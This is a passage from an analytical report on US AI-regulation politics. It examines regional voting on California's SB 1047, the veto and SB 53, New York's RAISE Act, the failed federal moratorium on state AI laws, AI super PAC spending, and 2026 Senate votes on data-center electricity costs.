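| Democrats | Yes | No | No vote recorded |
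| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly, San Francisco and Silicon Valley | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Assembly, elsewhere | 40 | 6 | 9 |
| Senate, San Francisco and Silicon Valley | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Senate, elsewhere | 26 | 0 | 1 |

The region's members are Matt Haney, Phil Ting, Diane Papan, Marc Berman, Alex Lee, Ash Kalra and Evan Low in the Assembly, and Wiener, Josh Becker, Dave Cortese and Aisha Wahab in the Senate. Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil, who had just left the Democratic Party, counts as a Republican, as in Plural Policy's list.

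In the Assembly, region made almost no difference among Democrats. Of those who voted, 86 percent from the technology region and 87 percent from elsewhere supported the bill. A bill needs 41 yes votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If missing votes count as reluctance, the region's Democrats look more supportive by comparison. Seven of the nine Democrats with no recorded vote were apparently in the chamber, since the Journal shows them voting on the items just before and after SB 1047, and none of the seven came from the Bay Area.

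Some of the 48 yes votes may also have been easy to cast because the bill already had enough votes to pass. Fortune (2024) first reported the result as 41–9. The bill needed 41 yes votes, and members seem to have added seven votes on each side after it reached that number.

The Senate vote fits the employment explanation better, although the evidence comes from one senator. Becker, whose district includes the headquarters of Google and Meta, was the only Democrat to vote no. Becker had voted for the bill in May, and it was weaker by August, so an objection to strict rules doesn't easily explain the change. But a senator can vote to keep a bill moving in the spring and still judge the final text more severely.

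Low cast the region's only no vote in the Assembly. He represented Cupertino, Sunnyvale and Santa Clara, where Apple and Nvidia are based, and was running that year for the Silicon Valley congressional seat of Anna Eshoo, who opposed the bill. But Berman, whose district overlapped with Becker's around Palo Alto and Mountain View, voted yes.

Across both chambers, two of the region's 11 voting Democrats (18 percent) opposed the bill, compared with six of the other 72 (8 percent). But these numbers are very small. If the eight no votes had been distributed at random among the voting Democrats, at least two would have come from the technology region about 29 percent of the time.

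San Francisco fits the employment explanation worst. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, so few places had more at stake in a rule for the largest models. All three of the city's state legislators, Wiener, Haney and Ting, voted yes, and Wiener wrote the bill. The city's mayor, London Breed, opposed it. Wiener may have cared about the subject, and Haney and Ting may have backed a colleague from their city. Their seats are also safe for Democrats, so if legislators respond to AI as Feigenbaum and Hall found they did to trade, local pressure should matter less there than in a competitive district.

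### Opposition from Congress

At least nine of California's 40 Democrats in the US House publicly opposed the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes this as a rare intervention in state politics. In an August 15 letter, eight of the Democrats asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Three of the signers, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, represented Silicon Valley. The other five were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa and Scott Peters, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill in a separate statement.

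Opposition to the bill among California's House Democrats was strongly regional. Five of them represented most of San Francisco and Silicon Valley, and four of the five opposed it: Pelosi, Eshoo, Lofgren and Khanna. The fifth, Kevin Mullin, did not sign the letter. Only five of the state's other 35 House Democrats publicly opposed the bill. Members stated their opposition in voluntary letters and statements, so the 31 who did not may have agreed with the opponents, disagreed or had no view.

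Lofgren made the widest range of arguments. According to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, she told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that companies would have to follow guidelines nobody had yet written. She also warned that California could become as unattractive to AI companies as Europe. After the veto, she repeated that rules should rest on empirical data and added that the federal government should make them (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California*, 2024).

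Khanna said that the bill would punish entrepreneurs without addressing legitimate concerns about AI. Pelosi was among the critics who argued that it would, in the words of ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, "kill California tech". Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi all raised the health of the local industry, but they spoke of innovation and companies and said little about the jobs of particular constituents.

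The joint letter defended open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and change. It said it was unreasonable to expect them "to completely control what end users do with their products" (quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). This objection is partly about the local economy too, since many startups build on open models, but it would apply equally to developers in other states.

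Supporters rejected both the economic and the federal argument. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply to Lofgren, called innovation and public safety complementary goals. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice called it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would obstruct a state. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the opponents to lead on national rules, including the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

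Wiener and Pelosi, who both represented San Francisco, took opposite sides on the bill, as did Kalra and Lofgren in San Jose and Berman and Eshoo in Palo Alto. The number of technology jobs in a city can't explain why two of its representatives disagreed.

Their roles in Congress may explain it better. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and she and Eshoo had helped write federal AI law, so a state bill competed with their own work. Members of Congress also raise more money than state legislators and deal with the largest companies on many other issues.

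### Companies, workers and unions

The bill's opponents listed in the Senate analysis include the California Chamber of Commerce, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the startup investor Y Combinator and dozens of startups. Wiener repeatedly pointed out that most of the startups would never have spent enough to fall under the bill. They may still have worried about losing access to open models made by companies the bill covered. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would protect the largest developers from new competitors.

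Companies also cited the local economy in opposing the bill. OpenAI said it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry coalition objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models rather than how people misuse them.

The industry was divided. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it found parts of the text "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports. Elon Musk, who owns another AI developer, thought California should probably pass the bill (Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024)).

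People who work in technology may not have shared their employers' view of the bill. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said they were even more likely than the general public to support it. That claim needs caution given its source, but it points to a weakness in explaining votes by local employment. Engineers in a district might want strict rules while their employers lobby for loose ones, and we can't tell from the number of technology jobs which group the representative listened to.

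The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members face competition from AI-generated voices and images, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. The state council of the Service Employees International Union and a council of iron workers also supported it. The bill did not restrict generated voices or images, so actors had little direct economic interest in it. SAG-AFTRA's support suggests that a group angry at AI companies over work may also back safety rules for those companies. It is weak evidence that combining labor grievances with safety concerns wins votes, since most Democrats supported the bill anyway. The official analysis lists the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent.

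The influence of donations is hard to separate from the influence of a legislator's district. An opinion article quoted by Currier says that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million in contributions from the technology industry. Any politician from Silicon Valley will receive money from people who work in technology, because those are the local residents with money to give. The total can't show whether donors bought influence or gave to politicians who already agreed with them.

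### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Near the start of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He used the figure to explain why he took regulation seriously, and did not mention companies leaving or Californians losing technology jobs anywhere in the message.

He objected to the bill's text, arguing that a threshold based on cost and computing power could miss small, specialized models that were just as dangerous, while imposing strict standards on harmless uses of large ones. He wanted rules to depend on where and how people used a model, and on better evidence about the risks. But he rejected the argument that only the federal government should act, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". His position therefore overlapped with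 Lofgren's on evidence but differed on federal authority.

Newsom also asked a group of academics to study the risks of leading models. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and startup founder who had opposed the bill (Fortune). Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message for going both too far and not far enough. The legislature did not override the veto. An override requires two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill had received enough yes votes in the Senate (30) but six too few in the Assembly (48).

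### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which required much less of developers than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Anthropic endorsed it. The bill reached its last stages in the Assembly on September 12, according to the California State Senate's daily summary. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047.

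Newsom's change of position is informative because California's economy had hardly changed. The state still had most of the leading AI companies, and he still had strong reasons to keep them. The text of the legislation had changed a great deal, which supports the view that his objections were sincere. But much of the industry also preferred the new text, so a governor who only wanted to please the companies would have acted the same way.

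New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, whose Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, represented part of Manhattan. Both chambers approved it by wide margins in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating lower fines and wording closer to California's law. New York has a large technology workforce, but the biggest AI developers are based in California. New York's law still isn't much tougher than California's, which suggests that the developers' presence isn't the main obstacle to strict rules.

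One reason is that legislators in different states copied each other and faced the same lobbyists. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private group, founded by Bores, in which nine Democratic legislators, including Wiener, from seven states share bill language and compare what companies tell them. Bores said that he and his co-sponsor dropped a section on outside audits partly because members elsewhere feared that a weakened version would become the most any state could demand. New York's law therefore lost a provision partly because of politics in other states, which no measure of New York's economy could predict. The group also includes legislators from small states such as Vermont and Rhode Island, which suggests that interest in regulating the largest AI developers exists both in places where they employ people and in places where they don't.

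### Jobs, lobbying or the text

Local employment explains the state votes poorly. It better explains opposition in Congress, which clustered in the technology region, but the members there differed from state legislators who answered to the same voters. Fear of those voters is also unlikely to have motivated some of them. Eshoo and Cárdenas signed the letter even though both were retiring that year and had no seat to protect or campaign to fund. They may have believed what they wrote, or have absorbed the industry's view over many years of working with it.

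Lobbying can explain more of the episode, including the August amendments, the opposition from startups that the bill exempted, and perhaps the gap between state and federal politicians, since members of Congress deal with the same companies on far more issues. But 75 of the legislature's 93 Democrats voted yes despite heavy lobbying. If lobbying had an effect, it was mainly on the bill's text and the governor, so a study of roll calls would miss most of it.

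Objections to the bill's text explain Newsom's two decisions well but don't explain Becker's two votes nearly as well. These objections also depend partly on where a politician comes from. A representative from Palo Alto often hears from open-source developers and will understand the problem with a badly drafted clause about them sooner than a colleague from Fresno. The local economy then influences the vote through what the legislator learns, as it may have done for Lofgren, even if nobody considers jobs or donations.

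Researchers could go further by comparing legislators who share constituents, such as Wiener and Pelosi, and adding records of who met with and funded each of them. They would need many more bills, because only eight Democrats voted against SB 1047 in August. Only one of the eight was a senator, and that senator had already changed sides once.

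## The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

New York and California could pass safety laws for the largest AI models because Congress had left states free to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend that freedom for ten years. This moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. The Senate removed it 99–1 after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had just negotiated. Blackburn often spoke about Tennessee's musicians, so a local industry may have changed national AI policy. The evidence comes from public statements and dates, which can narrow down her reasons but can't prove which one was decisive.

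### From the House to the Senate

The moratorium was a small part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, or H.R. 1, which contained much of President Trump's tax and spending program. Republicans advanced the bill through reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. The House passed it 215–214 on May 22, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 1*.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium would help small companies more than large ones. He also blamed state legislatures for obstructing a federal privacy law. In remarks reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks", and he expected them to resist federal AI rules in the same way.

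Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, linked the moratorium to broadband money. A June 5 version tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new grants for internet infrastructure (Reason, *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). In principle, a state could keep its AI laws by giving up its share of the new money. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the commerce secretary could use the provision to withhold other broadband funds too (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*).

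Tying the moratorium to broadband grants gave states an economic reason to oppose it that was unrelated to AI's effects on them. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, and some thought their states already had valuable AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders on June 27 to drop the moratorium. *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (Axios, 2025) lists the governors of Georgia, Wyoming and North Dakota among the signers. AI exposure is high in Georgia but low in Wyoming and North Dakota, so it is a poor explanation of who signed.

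Labor groups opposed the moratorium mainly because of how employers use AI to manage people. In *How Banning State Regulation of AI Harms Workers*, Steffens and Sanders (2025) warned about biased hiring software, pay set by algorithms, surveillance at work and the unpaid use of artists' work. They wrote much less about AI replacing workers.

### Tennessee's musicians

Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, signed the ELVIS Act in March 2024 at Robert's Western World, a Nashville music venue, Nashville Scene reports. The law protects artists from AI imitations of their voices and likenesses. Musicians are economically exposed to AI because generated songs compete with theirs and can take their listeners and royalties.

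Blackburn and Democratic Senator Chris Coons of Delaware had been working since 2023 on the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill with similar protections. On May 21, 2025, the day before the House vote, she chaired a hearing on AI-generated imitations. She said that the imitations threatened artists' livelihoods and that Tennessee needed the ELVIS Act's protections. Until Congress passed a law of its own, she added, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2025, hearing transcript).

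Six days later she made the economic argument in more detail. In *AI Could Endanger the Music Industry* (2025), published on the website of Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, she cited an estimate that AI could cut artists' incomes by a quarter within four years, and said the music industry supported more than 2.5 million American jobs. At a press conference with Cantwell on June 18, she devoted most of her opening remarks to the ELVIS Act and the people it protects, including singers, songwriters and publishers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

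Tennessee has "thousands" of recording artists, songwriters and musicians, according to Blackburn. They are a tiny share of the state's workers, so a measure of exposure based on employment would barely reflect them. But they are famous, part of the state's identity and represented by effective lobbyists. The country singer Martina McBride and the head of the record companies' trade association both testified at the May hearing. McBride said that income was the first concern for younger artists, but that after more than 30 years in music she worried more about fakes that made her appear to endorse things she didn't believe in.

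The ELVIS Act also mattered to at least one senator from a state without a comparable music industry. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Privacy Daily (2025) that she almost always favored states' rights but leaned toward the moratorium. She said she would probably stay with Cruz if he was correct that the moratorium would leave laws like the ELVIS Act alone. A study that compared senators' positions with the number of musicians in their states would miss this influence, because senators from other states also used Tennessee's interest as an argument.

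Concern for artists did not always lead senators to oppose the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina co-sponsored the NO FAKES Act with Blackburn but was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

### Why Blackburn abandoned the compromise

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a revised moratorium that would last five years instead of ten. News From The States reports that it would exempt some state laws, including those protecting children and creators, and that Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the change.

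The exemption covered only laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out that laws protecting people from AI often have to burden it, so companies could still challenge the ELVIS Act and laws on child sexual abuse images. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same objection about the ELVIS Act in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of reactions that the Senate Commerce Committee published. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American union federation, called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the original, despite its shorter term.

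On Monday, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), many of them concerned with children's online safety, wrote to Senate leaders to object to the deal. Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of technology, also complained that the senators had written the text without its input and released it late at night. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal during the Senate's overnight voting session and joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

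Tennessee's music industry is a good explanation for Blackburn's original opposition and for the exemption she negotiated. It explains her change of mind only if the warnings about the ELVIS Act persuaded her that the exemption wouldn't work. That is plausible, but she doesn't mention this in her statements.

Child safety better explains the timing. TIME (2025) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn pulled out after loud criticism, especially from people working on children's online safety. In a July 1 statement published by her office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she named her Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law as examples of what Congress should pass before blocking state laws. Her office added the NO FAKES Act to that list only in a later article, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025). Still, the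 July 1 statement mentioned "Tennessee creators" alongside children, and both groups had reason to dislike the same clause.

The governors' objections are less likely to have changed her mind. Lee, her own governor, signed their letter two days before she made the deal, so she was willing to compromise even after Lee had opposed the moratorium. The letter may have had more influence on other Republicans.

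Blackburn expressed distrust of large technology firms in most of what she said, and Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, shared it. In May he had co-led a bipartisan letter from dozens of attorneys general against the moratorium. He said in his office's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) that states and the federal government together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech". But Blackburn presumably distrusted these companies just as much when she made the deal on Sunday, so distrust alone does not explain why she dropped it on Monday.

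Most likely, musicians gave her a reason to fight the moratorium, and criticism from child-safety groups made the compromise too hard to defend. Children's safety is a concern in every state, so only the musicians' influence reflects local exposure.

Blackburn's public arguments had little to do with catastrophic risk, but her victory left New York and California free to regulate the largest AI models. People who cared about singers, children or broadband grants therefore protected laws that others wanted because of the dangers of advanced AI, without having to agree with them about those dangers.

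### Four votes and a misleading scorecard

Congress held four recorded votes that researchers might use to study the moratorium. The last three took place within three days, according to Inside Privacy.

| Date in 2025 | Chamber | Question | Result | Did the text include the moratorium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 22 | House | Pass the budget bill | 215–214 | Yes |
| July 1 | Senate | Remove the moratorium | 99–1 | Yes, until this vote |
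| July 1 | Senate | Pass the budget bill | 51–50 | No |
| July 3 | House | Accept the Senate's version | 218–214 | No |

The 99–1 vote was directly about AI, but it can't show which kinds of economic exposure mattered, because nearly all senators voted the same way, whether their states had many programmers, musicians or farms. It is also too lopsided to count toward NOMINATE scores.

The near-unanimous vote also overstates how much senators agreed. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. According to TIME, the moratorium became politically untenable without Blackburn, and Republicans gave up on it. By then, a senator who liked the idea gained nothing by voting for it. A vote on the compromise while it could still pass would have been much more informative, because senators who wanted to limit state laws could have voted differently from those who didn't.

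The House vote of May 22 divided members almost evenly, but it is a poor measure of their attitudes to AI because the moratorium was part of a huge bill that cut taxes and Medicaid and paid for a border wall. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, for example, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known that the moratorium was in it. In June she called the idea "incredibly irresponsible", according to Privacy Daily.

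The AFL-CIO's *2025 Legislative Scorecard* (2026) grades House members on an item called the "Cruz Amendment", which it describes as a ban on state and local AI laws. The AFL-CIO page for this vote gives a result of 218–214, which matches the House vote of July 3, not the May vote. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 189* identifies the July 3 vote, which the House clerk numbers 190, as the motion to accept the Senate's version of the budget bill.

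The Senate had removed the moratorium two days earlier, so the 218 members who voted yes on July 3 were not voting to ban state AI laws. The AFL-CIO may have confused the July vote with the one in May. Every Democrat and two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, opposed the bill in July, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Passes $3.4T Budget Reconciliation Bill, POTUS to Sign Tomorrow*. A researcher who trusted the AFL-CIO's label would therefore mistake a vote about taxes and spending for an almost perfect party split on AI. The printed scorecard's list of Senate votes also leaves out the 99–1 vote, the one roll call that concerned the moratorium.

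### New attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn of 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In November Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 sets of state rules. The AFL-CIO (2025), on behalf of unions with nearly 15 million members, urged representatives to keep preemption out of the bill. Congress dropped the proposal, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office.

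In December, Trump acted without Congress and issued an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed federal agencies to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some funding, such as money for rural broadband, from states that kept them. This revived the link to broadband funding that had angered Republicans in June, but members of Congress did not have to vote on it. Opponents challenged the order in court.

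Blackburn supported this new push. On December 19 she announced a plan for a single federal rulebook (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The plan included the NO FAKES Act and would let people sue companies that trained AI on their copyrighted work without permission. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Blackburn had discussed a national framework with Trump and worked with his AI adviser, David Sacks. It also credits her for the order's promise that a federal framework would respect copyrights and protect children.

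Blackburn supports a federal rulebook, so she probably did not oppose the moratorium out of a general belief in states' rights. In The Daily Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI*, she said she had fought the moratorium to preserve protections such as the ELVIS Act, and contrasted the moratorium with federal rules that would replace state laws. Musicians could accept preemption if the federal law protected them at least as well as Tennessee's. YouTube's head of music policy had praised the NO FAKES Act at the May 2025 hearing partly because it would remove the need for inconsistent state rules. Tennessee's interest seems to have influenced Blackburn's terms for accepting preemption more than whether she would accept it.

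A bill outside the budget process normally needs 60 Senate votes for cloture, which ends debate and lets the bill advance. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) therefore argued that Republicans would have to work with Democrats. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, who had defended the ten-year moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and in exchange create federal rules, including measures against catastrophic risks.

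The compromise drew opposition from several sides. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labor groups also objected, but still described the draft as the best chance yet for major federal action. Moore's office also announced that 203 state legislators opposed a moratorium.

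By September, Senate negotiators had a draft of their own. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would legally require AI companies to take care to prevent harm, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by early November, when the largest pro-industry campaign group was still seeking national rules to replace state laws. Without a roll call on either draft, we can't tell whether members from districts with different economies would have supported them.

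### Money from the AI industry

That campaign group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

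Such spending could change a legislator's position for reasons unrelated to the district. It could also make a local interest look more important than it is, if donors favor candidates from districts that already benefit from AI. But the spending can't explain the 99–1 vote, because Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the vote.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores's race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports slightly more spending on the race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

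This race was a poor test of whether money can weaken support for AI safety, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's critics outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and still lost, so Public First's money did not decide the race either. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

The networks were more cautious in the general election. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending in a safe seat is unlikely to change who wins, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had recognized how unpopular AI had become.

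Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the one that wants more regulation. The results therefore seem to reflect a poor election for Republicans more than voters' views on AI policy.

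There is little direct evidence that the AI industry's political spending changed legislators' positions. Darrell West of Brookings told NOTUS that the spending "obviously affects members of Congress", and NOTUS suggests that fundraising makes some Democrats reluctant to sound anti-AI. Neither identifies a member who changed a vote or dropped a bill because of the money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

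Money may still have deterred legislators in ways that wouldn't show up in election results. A member who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the bills members sponsored before and after August 2025. It should be largest among members who expected a difficult primary, and it should remain when researchers compare members of the same party from similar local economies.

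## Data centers and the Senate votes of 2026

People can see data centers being built and their electricity bills rising, and they have an obvious company to blame, so data centers should provoke a reaction like the one to Chinese imports. Local voters have mostly reacted that way. The Senate's votes in 2026 are harder to interpret because the bill that became law combined new charges for data centers with a rewrite of environmental rules. All the evidence is correlational or comes from reconstructing particular votes.

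### What a data center costs and what it brings

A utility may need new lines, substations or power plants to serve a data center, and regulators decide who pays for them. Suppose a utility builds a $300 million line for one data center and recovers $30 million a year from its customers. If regulators divide the cost by electricity use and the utility's 500,000 households use 40 percent of the power, those households pay $12 million a year, or $24 each. They pay nothing if the data center covers the whole cost, but if the data center closes early, they may have to pay its share too.

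Data centers also buy power in the same regional markets as everyone else. When demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for all buyers, and charging a data center for its own power line doesn't prevent that. But if the grid has spare capacity, a data center can lower other customers' rates because it helps pay for equipment that already exists.

The Department of Energy found that data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and expected their share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

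Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. According to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's research agency, JLARC, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. Once open, it employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Data centers keep generating tax revenue after construction ends, and in five Virginia localities with established data-center industries, that revenue ranged from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue.

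JLARC found that Virginia's electricity rates at the time divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, by 2040.

The people who pay these costs often don't receive the benefits. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, collects taxes from its data centers, while Dominion's customers in Richmond may help pay for the power plants and get none of that revenue. A legislator with no data center in the district may therefore have more reason to restrict the industry than one whose county budget depends on it. A researcher who measured exposure only by the location of data centers would expect the opposite.

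### The bill that Senate Democrats blocked

H.R. 9340 would have required utility regulators to consider, but not adopt, a federal standard under which large customers pay for the grid upgrades needed to serve them. The House passed the bill 417–3, but on September 30, 2026, it won only 57 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance, according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

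Democrats called the bill too weak. "They want it optional, which means zero. We want it mandatory," said Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) also described the bill as "relatively toothless". Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had proposed an alternative that would direct federal regulators to write rules making large customers pay.

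The election gave Democrats another reason to vote no. The bill's sponsor, Jon Husted, was an Ohio Republican in a close race, and his opponent's ads called him the "face of data centers". As lieutenant governor, he had helped promote Ohio as a place to build them. In a memo, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that he could lose the seat because of data centers. Husted told reporters that his bill was the only way for senators to show voters "whose side you're on" before the midterms.

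Local exposure can explain why Husted wanted the bill, but it can't easily explain why Senate Democrats blocked it. Nearly every House Democrat had supported it, and they represent many of the same voters. The main difference was that the House majority could pass the bill without Democratic votes, while Senate Democrats could stop it, deny Husted a victory and hold out for a stronger version.

### What the Affordability and Jobs Act does

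Heinrich and three other senators had already introduced a stronger version that month, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The other three were the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and the Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah.

BAAJA directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States can use the money to lower existing customers' rates, and utilities must report separately how much power they sell to data centers. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimated that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. The amount will depend on how regulators write and enforce the rules.

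Most of the act's nearly 500 pages concern permits for energy and other infrastructure. Blum reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) that the act speeds up approvals for power lines, solar farms and pipelines, narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for a president to withdraw permits. It also shortens the deadline for suing over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

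BAAJA could therefore make each data center more expensive for its owner while making it easier to build more of them. Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" despite its broader text, because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Both halves of the act could help households, since faster construction of power plants might also hold down electricity prices, though new data centers might use up all the additional power.

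### From 73 votes to 62

The Senate voted on BAAJA seven times in November. The table gives the tallies from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026).

| Date | Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 9 | End debate on whether to take up the bill (cloture) | 73 | 25 |
| November 10 | Take up the bill | 62 | 21 |
| November 16 | End debate on the permitting text (cloture) | 70 | 27 |
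| November 18 | Waive budget rules | 70 | 26 |
| November 18 | Adopt the permitting text | 69 | 27 |
| November 18 | End debate on the whole bill (cloture) | 65 | 31 |
| November 19 | Pass the bill | 62 | 33 |

The House approved the American Affordability and Jobs Act 249–176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor, and President Trump signed it two days later. The White House promotes faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

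Senators used an unrelated House bill, H.R. 2347, as the vehicle for the permitting legislation, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Seventy Senators Close Debate on a Permitting Bill Riding a Tax Bill* (2026). Official records still list the bill under a title about the taxation of damages for sexual abuse, so a search of the roll calls for "data center" would miss all seven votes.

The cloture votes mattered more than the vote on passage because 41 senators could have blocked the bill at cloture, whereas passage needed only a majority. After 65 senators had voted to end debate, a senator could vote no on November 19 to please constituents or environmental groups without risking the bill's defeat.

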